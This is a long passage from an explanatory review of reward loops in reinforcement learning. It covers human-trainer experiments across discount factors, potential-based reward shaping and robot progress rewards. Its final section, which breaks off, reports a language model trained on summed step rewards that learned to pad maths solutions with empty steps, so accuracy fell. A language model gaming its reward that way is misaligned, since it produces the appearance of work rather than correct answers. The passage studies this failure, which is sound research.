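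## What happens to looping when experimenters vary the discount factor?

Knox and Stone trained agents on one task, with the same rewards, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. At low values the agents reached the goal, but at γ = 1 every agent ended up never reaching it.

The rewards came from people, who watched an agent and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. Nearly all earlier researchers who trained agents this way had chosen discount factors between 0 and 0.9, lower than usual, and nobody had remarked on it. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% as much as an immediate one.

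### Why people's rewards contain loops

People who train agents tend to give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 46 people in two earlier studies and found that 45 had given more reward than punishment, while the other had given equal amounts. Good performance by the agents doesn't explain this, because eight of these people gave more reward than punishment to Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game.

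One possible reason is that people reward each step that looks right but don't penalize many wrong ones. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for every step towards the goal, including the last, and 0 for a step back. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect 1, or it can keep stepping back and forward, collecting 1 each time it steps forward. If the next step's reward is not discounted, repeating this loop forever is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than the reward for finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62.

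If the trainer also subtracts p for each step back, pacing is worth (γ − p)/(1 − γ²), and the agent prefers to finish only if

p > γ² + γ − 1.

The punishment for a step back has to be above 0.19 at γ = 0.7, 0.71 at γ = 0.9 and 0.97 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the trainer has to punish a step back about as strongly as they praise a step forward.

### Nineteen trainers' rewards in one task

Knox and Stone's first experiment used mountain car, in which a simulated car has to drive back and forth across two hills to reach the top of one. They used recorded feedback from 19 people who had taught this task to build a model of how much reward each person would give for any action in any state. Each model served as a fixed reward function for new agents. Each agent had 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps, and Knox and Stone judged it on the last 500 attempts.

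At a discount factor of γ = 1, the agent used up its 400 steps on every attempt with all 19 models, which is the worst possible result. The same happened with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all five kept repeating roughly the same circuit.

These agents were good at collecting reward. With every model, the agent earned more predicted reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 of the 19 models, every discount factor that gave the worst performance also gave more reward than any that gave better performance.

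At γ = 1, the agents learned to reach the goal and did so for a while, then quickly got worse until they never reached it. Someone who stopped training early would have had no reason to suspect a loop.

The weakness of this experiment is that the 19 people had originally taught agents with γ = 0, which took whichever action had the highest predicted reward. These agents did not take into account the future reward they could collect by looping, so their trainers had no reason to avoid creating loops. Knox and Stone suspect that trainers adjust their rewards to the agent they are teaching. The results show how agents with a high γ behave when given these rewards, but the same people might have rewarded such agents differently.

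### Teaching a far-sighted robot live

To allow for that, Knox and Stone had 42 people each teach a simulated robot that was already using one of five discount factors. The robot had to cross a grid of 30 cells, and the shortest route took 19 steps. It knew the layout and kept updating its plan based on a model of the rewards its trainer had given so far. A session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps, which took about four minutes.

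| γ | Trainers | Robots that reached the goal five times | Final reward models with a positive circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7 | not stated | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

Knox and Stone show the success rates only in a bar chart, so the counts in the third column are inferred from the group sizes and significance tests. They used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the discount factor had no effect. That probability was 0.0006 for γ = 0 against γ = 1, 0.0325 for γ = 0 against 0.9, and 0.44 for γ = 0 against 0.7. The difference between 0 and 1 is convincing even with so few people. The difference between 0 and 0.9 would not be significant after a standard correction for making three comparisons, and the groups are too small to rule out a moderate drop at 0.7.

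Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit, or reward loop. These included all ten models at γ = 0, where every robot still succeeded because it considered only the next step's reward.

The trainers adapted their feedback to the discount factor. At γ = 0, all of them gave more reward than punishment, while at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot barely responded to reward and that only punishment worked.

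At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal were those whose trainers gave a ratio of reward to punishment above a certain threshold, and this threshold fell as γ rose. The pacing example predicts this pattern, because a trainer has to punish more heavily at a higher γ to make finishing worthwhile. Since people usually praise success, one would otherwise expect the successful robots to have received more praise.

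Loops probably weren't the only problem at γ = 1. Two of the seven trainers in that condition ended with rewards that contained no positive circuit, yet only one robot reached the goal five times. The planning method may have contributed. The robot updated its value estimates about 40 times per step, and at γ = 1 the estimates keep growing for as long as a loop's total reward is positive. If the trainer then makes that total equally negative, the estimates take roughly as long to fall as they took to grow. At γ = 0.99, about a third of any excess disappears on every step.

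### When reaching the goal isn't the end

Knox and Stone called positive circuits their "speculative explanation" for these results, since far-sighted robots might be harder to teach for some other reason. They tested the explanation in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014) by keeping γ high and changing what happened at the goal. The robot now went straight back to the start, and the learner counted the rewards that followed as consequences of reaching the goal.

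This matters because generosity favours delay only if the task ends. Suppose a trainer adds the same amount c to the reward for every step. In a task that never ends, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so it can't change which is best. In a task that ends after T steps, it adds

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

which is larger the longer the agent takes. In the pacing example, an agent that keeps walking the route and restarting earns 1 on every step. Pacing can't match that, even if the trainer never punishes a step back.

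With 107 new trainers on the same grid, the far-sighted robots did well. Of the 23 robots with γ = 0.99, 19 reached the goal five times within 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. Results did not differ significantly among the discount factors below 1, and robots with generous trainers no longer did worse.

The robots trained at γ = 0.99 had also learned more about the task. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route just before the goal, 9 of the 19 successful robots found another way to reach it. Only 1 of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values.

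These trainers came from a different group than the original 42, so comparing the two experiments is a little risky. A later experiment avoids this by randomly assigning people to an ending or a continuing version of a task, both at γ = 0.99. The grid also had a pit closer to the start than the goal was. In the ending version, falling into the pit ended the run, so a trainer who only punished would probably teach the robot to head for the pit. Robots in the continuing version were far more likely to reach the goal ten times (p < 0.0001, with 15 and 16 trainers in the two groups). This is the best evidence that the ending causes much of the trouble at high γ.

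All of these robots used a planner that updated every cell equally often, which isn't practical in a large world. Knox and Stone also tested a planner that simulated 40-step routes from the robot's current position, and so updated nearby cells more often. In the continuing version of the grid without a pit, at γ = 0.99, robots with this planner first reached the goal after 272 steps on average, compared with 93 for robots with the planner that updated all cells equally.

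They suspect that generous rewards were again the cause, but in a different way. Every cell starts with an estimated value of zero, so when most rewards are positive, the cells the robot has updated have higher estimates than the ones it hasn't. The robot stays near them and collects more reward there, which raises their estimates further. It rarely gets close enough to the goal for the trainer to reward it there.

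This is a failure of learning, not an optimal loop. Knox and Stone replayed four training sessions up to the point where the trainer's rewards already made the shortest route best. The full planner's values reflected this, but the local planner often hadn't updated distant cells even once. Making the task continue brought no detectable improvement in the grid with the local planner.

The continuing version helped more in mountain car, where the experimenters reused the 19 reward models with another locally biased learner. It did better at every discount factor from 0.3 up, by 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99, but performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7.

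In the episodic version of the grid with the pit, the local planner did better than the full planner (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone suspect this was because the local planner was less likely to find the loops.

### Reward or comment?

A rival reading is that people use feedback to tell the agent whether its last action was right or wrong, not as reward for it to add up. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used reward loops to test this. A teacher who expects the learner to maximise reward should avoid creating loops, while a teacher who is only commenting on actions has no reason to.

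In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, the learner was a virtual dog on a 3×3 grid. It had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house, without entering the four garden tiles. Thirty-nine people saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also said whether a dog would accept certain mixtures of reward and punishment, such as two scoldings followed by two praises. The researchers used these answers to decide whether a loop through the garden would give the dog a net reward, so they didn't have to assume how many treats make up for a shock.

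Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one reward loop, even though the feedback averaged −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. People can therefore create loops without giving feedback that is positive on average. Similarly, in Knox and Stone's grid, half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward created a positive circuit.

The 39 people created these loops in two main ways. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, but a dog can still gain more reward than it loses by returning to the start of the path through the garden. Another 16 rewarded almost any move onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn rewards by walking back and forth.

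Ho and colleagues then ran three experiments with 180 people each, who taught a virtual dog or child over ten rounds. Some learners maximised reward, while others treated the feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. People taught both sorts to stay on the path, but were better at getting the second sort to complete the task. They didn't reduce their rewards more for the learners that exploited them. A simulated teacher that rewarded only reaching the goal and punished mistakes could train every learner, so the task was teachable.

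People eventually cut back on praise. In two other experiments, the dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of feedback, then walked a six-step loop. One group gave it a total of 0.67 for the loop after two perfect rounds. A second group gave it 0.19 after seven, which wasn't significantly different from zero. Knox and Stone's trainers also became more punishing at high discount factors. Their sessions lasted up to 300 steps, compared with at most 100 in Ho and colleagues' interactive experiments, so the trainers had longer to notice that praise wasn't working.

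Both accounts predict loops, but they explain the success at γ = 0 differently. For Knox and Stone, a low γ makes the agent ignore the future rewards that make a loop attractive. If feedback is a comment, the agent should choose the action with the best comment, which is what an agent with γ = 0 does. Knox and Stone's experiments can't separate the two explanations, and neither can the continuing task, because an agent that earns praise on every correct step will follow the route at any γ between 0 and 1.

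Other work supports the idea that feedback is partly a message. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already designed learners that interpret feedback as communication and allow for differences between trainers, some of whom use silence as a signal. *Punishment*, a study of how people punish each other, found that people expect a punishment that causes the recipient no loss to work as well as one that does, provided it communicates something.

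### Varying γ with programmed rewards

When the reward is programmed, there is no need to interpret what a trainer meant by it. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) studies agents that trace nerve fibres through brain scans. The agents earn reward for each step that follows the local fibre direction, and a run ends when they reach grey matter, so they may circle in the white matter to keep earning reward. For most agents, the discount factor chosen by tuning was between 0.5 and 0.85, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99.

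The paper suggests that a low γ may discourage looping because turning round temporarily reduces the agent's reward. A short-sighted agent discounts the later gains too heavily to accept that loss, just as an agent in the pacing example won't step back if γ is low enough. This is only a hypothesis, and Théberge and colleagues had earlier found that higher discount factors generally gave better results, although they tried none below 0.85.

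A low γ can also keep an agent collecting a small recurring reward. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) varied γ from 0.1 to 1 for a planning agent that could take a reward of 4 on every step or pursue a larger, delayed reward. At γ = 0.4 and below, it kept taking the small reward and earned 792 in total. At 0.6 and above, it earned 33,000, and at 0.5 it switched erratically between the two. This resembles the low end of the toy world's range, where the agent discounts the distant finish too heavily to pursue it.

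When every step has a cost, raising γ can make an agent finish the task. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and the goal at one end. An agent at the other end can stay there forever at a cost of 1 per step, or take five steps to the goal at costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. At γ = 0.9, staying has a total discounted cost of 10 and the route about 11.4, so the agent never goes to the goal. At γ = 0.95, the totals are 20 for staying and about 13.1 for the route, so it does. Staying loses 1 on every step, so it isn't a reward loop, but the agent still prefers it at γ = 0.9 because discounting shrinks the total of the endless small costs below that of the route.

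## Why do rewards for progress make agents go in circles?

A reward for progress makes an agent go in circles when the agent gains more reward for moving forward than it loses for moving back. Potential-based shaping prevents this by subtracting reward when the agent moves back, but its guarantee depends on how the designer handles discounting and the end of an episode.

### The bicycle and the soccer player

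Randløv and Alstrøm wanted to teach a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it instead circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because they had rewarded it for riding towards the goal but had not punished it for riding away.

Suppose an agent riding a bicycle starts 1,000 metres from its goal and earns a reward of 1 for every metre it gets closer. Riding straight there earns 1,000. If it rides in a circle with a 20-metre radius instead, it gets 40 metres closer to the goal during one half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other. If there is no penalty for moving away, each lap earns 40, so 25 laps earn as much as riding to the goal, and the agent can earn more by continuing to circle.

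With any discounting, the agent would probably get more from a reward like this by riding almost to the goal first, earning on every metre, and circling there instead of near the start. It may have circled near the start because that was the first loop it could manage, before it could hold a course for long.

Parr (2024) explains the circling differently in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides. In Parr's account, the extra reward was for balancing, and the agent circled because turning towards the goal risked a fall. Such a reward could also produce a loop, since an agent can earn it on every step. But Randløv and Alstrøm themselves blamed the lack of a penalty for riding away from the goal.

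The other standard case is a robot soccer player whose designers added a reward for getting the ball. Parr describes an agent that "vibrates", touching the ball continually and never trying to score. Getting the ball is progress towards scoring, but the robot can step away without losing reward and then get the ball again. If a goal is worth 10, a touch is worth 0.5 and the robot can touch the ball on every second step, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, endless touching is worth about 25, more than the goal.

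### What a retreat has to cost

Klassen's example has four positions in a row, followed by a goal. Each move gives a reward of -1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move towards the goal except the final one. The table, which ignores discounting, compares this with a rule that also subtracts 3 for each move back.

| Reward rule | Move forward | Move back | Forward and back | Straight to the goal |
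|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| 3 extra for moving forward | 2 | −1 | 1 | 106 |
| 3 extra forward, 3 less back | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the one-sided bonus, an agent that paces forward and back 107 times earns more than one that goes straight to the goal. If each move back also subtracts 3, the agent loses 2 on each round trip, as it did under the original rewards.

Klassen gets the last rule by assigning potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal. The extra reward for each move is then the change in potential, so the extra rewards add up to zero on any route that returns to its starting position.

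### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a theorem that also covers discounting. Their paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), traces several well-known reward-shaping bugs to extra rewards that are not potential-based. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding F to the original reward function leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

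To see why, follow an agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, counting the first step's reward in full. The extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every later potential, so after n steps only two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as the run continues. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The shift is the same on every possible path, so it is also the same on average when transitions are random. Klassen adds that because the shift is the same for all policies, not just the optimal ones, a policy that is nearly optimal under the new rewards is also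 nearly optimal under the old ones.

A cycle of three states shows what the discount factor in the formula does. The agent can only go from A to B, B to C, and C back to A. Their potentials are 0, 1 and 2, respectively, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| | Potential-based | Plain difference | Gains only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| C to A | −2 | −2 | 0 |
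| Undiscounted total per lap | −0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| Discounted total per lap, from A | 0 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| Circling for ever, from A | 0 | 1.03 | 7.01 |

"Plain difference" means Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor. It sums to zero over a lap, so it passes Chen and colleagues' undiscounted test for loop-neutral rewards, and the lap isn't a reward loop as defined earlier. A discounting agent still gains from the lap because it is rewarded for advancing before it is penalized for retreating, and the later penalty is discounted more.

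That small gain can change what the agent does. Suppose A also has a door that ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the door's potential is 0. Without extra rewards, the agent leaves at once because circling earns nothing. If the extra reward is the plain difference in potential, the agent circles instead, because circling now earns 1.03. With potential-based rewards, it still leaves.

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change to the reward function can alter the best policy in some world. The core of the argument compares two ways of getting from s to a final state e, directly or through s′. The extra rewards on the two routes are

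F(s, e) and F(s, s′) + γF(s′, e).

If the two routes give the same total extra reward for every s and s′, then F is potential-based, with Φ(s) = −F(s, e) and Φ(e) = 0. If the totals differ by δ for some pair, we can build a world in which these are the only two routes and the original rewards favour the route with less extra reward by δ/2. Adding the extra rewards then makes the agent choose the other route.

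The converse applies when the designer doesn't know the world in advance. In a known world, other extra rewards can be harmless, such as a reward for an item the agent can collect only once.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem holds for any potential, but a good one speeds up learning. Klassen notes that if Φ(s) equals the best return available from s, the best return under the new rewards is zero everywhere, which makes learning easy. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each move succeeded with probability 0.8. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the remaining return.

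In another experiment the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential also rose with the number of flags it had. The state included that number, so the agent received a reward for progress at each flag but couldn't collect the same flag again.

A poor potential can slow learning, as Parr points out, but the best policy stays the same. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another way to understand this. A Q-value is a learner's estimate of the return from taking an action in a state. Wiewiora proves that a learner whose Q-values start at the potentials makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards instead. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate, which the learner corrects with experience.

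Potential-based rewards can contain a harmless reward loop. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still where the potential is −10 receives −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 on every step. If it stays there for ever, the total discounted value is 10. An agent that moves from there to a goal with potential 0 also receives 10, all at once, so the shaping rewards give it no reason to prefer either option and its choice still depends on the original rewards.

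### When the guarantee fails

The discount factor in F has to be the one the agent uses. If the designer uses a different number g, the potentials no longer cancel. The agent behaves as if it also received

(g − γ)Φ(s)

each time it entered a state s. With g = 1, γ = 0.99 and a potential of 10, that is 0.1 for every step it spends there. If g is smaller than γ, high potential becomes a cost instead, and the agent has a reason to avoid progress.

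How the episode ends also matters. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) starts from the two shaping terms that remain after n steps. The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, but γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where and when the episode ends, and if it ends at sₙ, no later term cancels γⁿΦ(sₙ).

In Grześ's example, an agent can end the episode in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping it compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ and chooses the first whenever γ is above about 0.1. It keeps the gain from entering the first state because the episode ends there. If the episode never ended, the agent would lose (1 − γ) × 1,000 on every later step spent in that state, and these losses would exactly cancel the gain.

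Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in, including states where a step limit cuts the episode off, which designers can easily overlook. Suppose a corridor takes 10 steps to cross, and the potential is the number of steps covered so far. Finishing earns a bonus of 5, rewards are not discounted, and each run stops after 100 steps. The designer sets the potential to zero at the finish but leaves it unchanged at the cut-off.

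An agent that goes straight through the corridor collects 1 on each of the first nine steps. On the tenth it gains the bonus of 5 but loses 9 in potential, which leaves it with a total reward of 5. An agent that paces beside the finish until time runs out avoids that deduction and ends with 8 or 9. It therefore never finishes, even though each step back loses exactly what a step forward gains. If the potential is also set to zero at the cut-off, pacing gives a total reward of 0 and the agent finishes.

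That remedy assumes that the learner treats the cut-off as a real ending. Pardo and colleagues instead recommended adding the estimated value of the state where a run stopped. Under the shaped rewards, that estimate is already lower by the state's potential, so a designer who used this method and also set the potential to zero would deduct the potential twice.

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead of the last potential, but explains that this doesn't work because it leaves γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁) uncancelled. The agent's choice therefore still depends on the potential of the state just before the end.

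Klassen states that, without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach a terminal state. A world where the agent can circle forever does not meet this condition. The extra rewards still sum to zero on every closed route, so they add nothing to a lap, but comparing infinite returns is difficult, as it already is without shaping.

### A humanoid trained without the discount

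Parr notes that people sometimes leave the discount factor out of the shaping formula. Jeon, Heim and colleagues did this deliberately in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), because training was unstable with the discount included. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds, using γ = 0.99 for the returns and γ = 1 in the shaping rewards.

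One possible reason is that discounting the potential can make the shaping reward negative even when the agent makes progress. At γ = 0.99, a robot with a potential of 0.9 gets a positive shaping reward only if it raises that potential above 0.909 in a single step. This robot made 100 decisions a second, so its posture may change very little in one step. Jeon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the discount can change both the size and the sign of the reward.

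Leaving out the discount gives up the guarantee, but the effect here was small. The potentials measured how upright the robot was, how close it was to a target height and how well its joints were placed. With Jeon and colleagues' weights, the missing discount is equivalent to a reward of at most 0.06 per step for good posture, compared with up to 15 per step for matching the commanded speed.

They compared this with giving the posture rewards directly on every step, which could earn the robot up to 11 per step for as long as it held the pose. Potential-based rewards made learning only slightly faster, but the results varied less between runs. They were also far less sensitive to the reward weights, which the researchers varied from a tenth to ten times their chosen values. As the direct rewards grew, the robot gave up more of its running performance to hold the pose. At the chosen weights,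 it ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct rewards and 0.639 metres with potential-based ones, against a target of 0.60.

That 2023 study covers one robot and one task. The direct posture reward is still a good example of a one-state loop, though here the designers wanted the robot to keep going.

### Does the plain difference make a robot stall near the goal?

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate from camera images how far a robot has got with a task, on a scale from 0 to 1. They make a stronger claim about the missing discount, arguing that if the robot's reward is only the increase in this estimate, a discounting agent will prefer to reach a high-progress state and stay there instead of completing the task. They call this the "semantic trap".

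Their algebra is correct. For an endless run, the discounted sum of plain differences is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …).

The agent therefore does best when its later potentials are high, as if it received (1 − γ)Φ on each step. But it doesn't follow that it will stop short of the goal. If the task ends on step T with an estimated progress of 1, and the agent receives the reward for that last step, the ending contributes

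γᵀ⁻¹ × 1,

which is exactly what the agent would get for holding a progress of 1 for ever from then on. Hovering at 0.9 from the same step contributes only 0.9 times as much. The ending term appears in Tan and colleagues' own derivation, but they then let the length of the run grow without limit, and the term disappears. That step is valid for a robot that never finishes. It leaves out the robot that does.

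One step before the end, a robot at 0.9 earns 0.1 by finishing and 0 by staying, so it should finish. If it prefers stalling or values both options equally, something else must be wrong. The table gives the value, from that point on, of finishing at once and of waiting forever, with γ = 0.99.

| How the last step counts | Finish | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference, finish counts as progress 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
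| Plain difference, no reward for the last step | 0 | 0 |
| Plain difference, progress reset to 0 at the finish | −0.9 | 0 |
| Potential-based plus 1 for finishing, potential 0 at the finish | 0.1 | −0.9 |

When changes in progress are the only reward, an agent has no reason to finish if the training program ends the episode before giving the last reward. If the program instead resets progress to zero at the finish, the agent gets a large negative reward for finishing and learns to avoid it. Setting the potential, the measure of progress, to zero at the end is correct in Grześ's formula, where the agent still gets a separate reward for the task.

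A progress estimate that reaches 1 too early causes a similar problem. If the model already outputs 1 when a plug is resting beside its socket, the robot earns nothing more by inserting the plug. Tan and colleagues found such errors when they tested models on 180 recorded attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. GPT-5 classified 83.9% of the attempts correctly, but often classified near misses as successes. Their own model, which used several cameras, classified 92.8% correctly.

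Risk can also make the robot stall, and Tan and colleagues mention risky routes to completion. Suppose a robot's progress is at 0.9 and it can try to finish, but a failed attempt drops the object for good and leaves progress at 0.2. It gains 0.1 if it succeeds and loses 0.7 if it fails, so it tries only if the chance of success is above 87.5%. A robot rewarded only for finishing would try at any chance above zero.

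Discounting doesn't affect the decision in that case, since an agent with γ = 1 would make the same one, but it does matter when the robot can recover. If the robot regains the lost 0.7 all at once 20 steps later, failing lowers its return by about 0.13 at γ = 0.99, so it tries only if its chance of success is above about 56%. With γ = 1, the loss and the recovery would cancel, and it would always try. Rewarding the plain difference in progress can therefore trap the agent, but only if there is also risk or a badly handled ending.

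### What the Robo-Dopamine experiments found

Tan and colleagues replaced the plain difference with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and added a reward of 1 for completing the task. On three real-world tasks, the full method succeeded in 85.0% of attempts on average, compared with 41.3% without potential-based shaping. They report that robots trained without it reached good-enough states and then stopped making progress.

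The drop is large and fits the predicted stagnation, but it doesn't show that stalling was the best policy under the plain difference. If the weaker version also lacked the separate reward for completion, the experiment changed two things at once. Another possible explanation is that the learner couldn't detect the advantage of finishing. In the table, finishing beats waiting by only 0.1 under the plain difference, compared with 1 under the full reward, so an error of 0.1 in the progress estimate could hide the smaller advantage.

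Other changes to the system also lowered success. The rate fell to 63.2% when the progress model was not first adapted to the task using a single human demonstration. Tan and colleagues attribute this drop to the model sometimes rewarding bad actions and penalizing good ones. When the model used only one of its three ways of estimating progress, success fell to between 62.5% and 70.0%.

In the wider tests, the robot succeeded 95.2% of the time on eight real-world tasks with the full method and 68.0% with a reward for completion only. The two used different learning algorithms, so the reward may not explain all of the gap. On ten simulated tasks, the success rates were nearly equal (81.0% and 79.9%), but the full method needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to reach 80% of its final rate. This fits the theorem, which implies that shaping should help an agent learn faster without changing which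 policy is best.

The completion reward is the more fragile part of the method. An error in the potential doesn't break the guarantee if the calculation uses the same value when the robot enters a state and when it leaves, because the two terms still cancel. But Tan and colleagues also count the task as complete when the progress estimate reaches 0.95, so a robot can receive the full reward for an unfinished task if the model overestimates its progress. The episode also has to end at that point. Otherwise the robot could stay at or above the threshold and collect 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99.

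### Robots with learned progress rewards in 2026

Robot researchers use progress rewards for the same reason Randløv and Alstrøm did. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a signal at the end of a task doesn't show whether the robot is currently advancing, standing still or undoing earlier work. A trained model now usually estimates the progress, and several 2026 systems use that estimate as a potential.

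*Event2Reward* (2026) follows the theorem closely. It keeps the environment's reward for completing the task, adds the discounted difference between successive progress estimates, and sets the potential to zero at terminal states. It also stresses that the estimate should fall when the robot loses something it had achieved. Otherwise the robot could earn a positive reward for undoing its progress.

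*AtomicRL* (2026) divides a long task into short ones and calculates the potential from the current short task and the progress within it. The researchers do not clip negative shaping rewards. Clipping them would bring back the bicycle's one-sided reward. However, they set the last shaping reward of an episode to zero, even when time runs out, which is the approach Grześ rejected.

A robot trained this way keeps the potential of the state just before the end. If it is nearly finished when time runs out, it keeps about as much as a robot that completes the task at that moment, and only the separate task reward distinguishes them. Discounting makes the leftover potential worth more when the episode ends sooner, which favours finishing early but would also favour failing early from a high-progress state. The researchers reduce the weight of the shaping reward during training, which should also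 reduce any such distortion.

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses the potential-based formula with a progress estimate learned from expert videos, and claims that this guarantees an unchanged optimal policy. But the reward it defines is only the shaping term. If there is no task reward as well, every policy has the same discounted return in an endless run, −Φ(s₀), so there is no preferred policy for the theorem to preserve. The agent then has to learn from something the theorem doesn't cover, most likely the potential it keeps when an episode ends.

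That would still be a useful signal, because it favours episodes that end with high progress. *ProgAgent* reports success rates in simulation of 98.8% for pressing a button, 73.5% for opening a door and 72.6% for closing a window. These figures may show that the progress estimate is good, but they are not evidence for the guarantee.

*Grana* (2026) still uses plain differences, the form that *Robo-Dopamine* warns against. It divides recorded robot behaviour into short sequences of actions and gives each one the discounted sum of its changes in estimated progress. By the calculation above, this should favour finishing as long as the recorded successes end with estimated progress near 1 and the last change counts. *Grana* also uses progress changes as weights that determine how strongly the robot imitates each recorded action. This use can't produce a loop, because a robot that only imitates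 isn't adding up future rewards and so gains nothing by collecting the same reward again.

All of these systems rely on the progress estimate to guide learning, even where errors in the estimate can't change the best policy. *RARM* (2026) reports that existing models can give high rewards to states that look right but are physically wrong, and that unreliable estimates are especially harmful in long tasks such as folding cloth. *ProgAgent* tries to limit such errors by training its model to predict low progress, with high uncertainty, for what the robot does while exploring. *Robo-Dopamine* has an optional check that estimates progress once from the starting state and once from the goal, and gives the result less weight when the two disagree.

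An accurate potential can also cause problems. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes that in robot manipulation, near misses such as dropping an object at the last step are very close to success, and that the robot can get stuck where the potential is flat. To address this, it adds a second potential that rises with each milestone the robot reaches, and includes the milestones in the state. If a milestone stays on record after a drop, the robot keeps its milestone potential and can't get the same increase again by picking the object back up.

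## Do language models trained on step-by-step rewards fall into the same loops?

Language models can fall into a very similar loop. In 2024, researchers trained a language model on maths problems, rewarding it for every step of its solutions. The model learned to add empty steps, and the share of problems it got right fell from 25% to 11%.

### Why more steps bring more reward

A language model solves a maths problem by writing text, which a program can divide into steps, for example at each blank line. An *outcome reward* is a single number for the whole solution, often 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A *process reward* is a number for one step, usually from a second model called a process reward model. This second model can judge whether a step is correct in itself or estimate how much it contributes to reaching the right answer (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing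 Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). Process rewards have the same appeal as progress rewards for robots.

The problem arises when the training program adds up the rewards for each step. This training usually has no discounting, so a late step counts as much as an early one. If every score is between 0 and 1, no step can lower the total. Five steps that score 0.9 each add up to 4.5, while twenty such steps add up to 18. The total stays finite only because the length of the text is limited.

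A language model can solve the problem and also write extra steps before or after the answer, whereas the agent in the toy world had to give up finishing to keep circling. When the step rewards are summed, the best policy is therefore to solve the problem correctly and add as many extra steps as the length limit allows. The agent with a clock behaved similarly, circling until it had just enough time left to finish.

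The padding isn't strictly a loop, because the model never returns to the same state. Its state is the question plus everything it has written so far, and each step makes that text longer. Only the kind of step that earns reward recurs. The argument that one worthwhile lap makes every further lap worthwhile doesn't apply here, because the reward model may score the fiftieth empty step differently from the first. But the total reward keeps growing as long as the next empty step scores above zero, much as Whidden's Pokémon agent kept earning rewards from new combinations of flowers and water.

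### Empty steps in maths solutions

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of such loops. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and tested it on MATH, a set of difficult problems. The model earned 5 for a correct answer, plus a score for each step from a process reward model.

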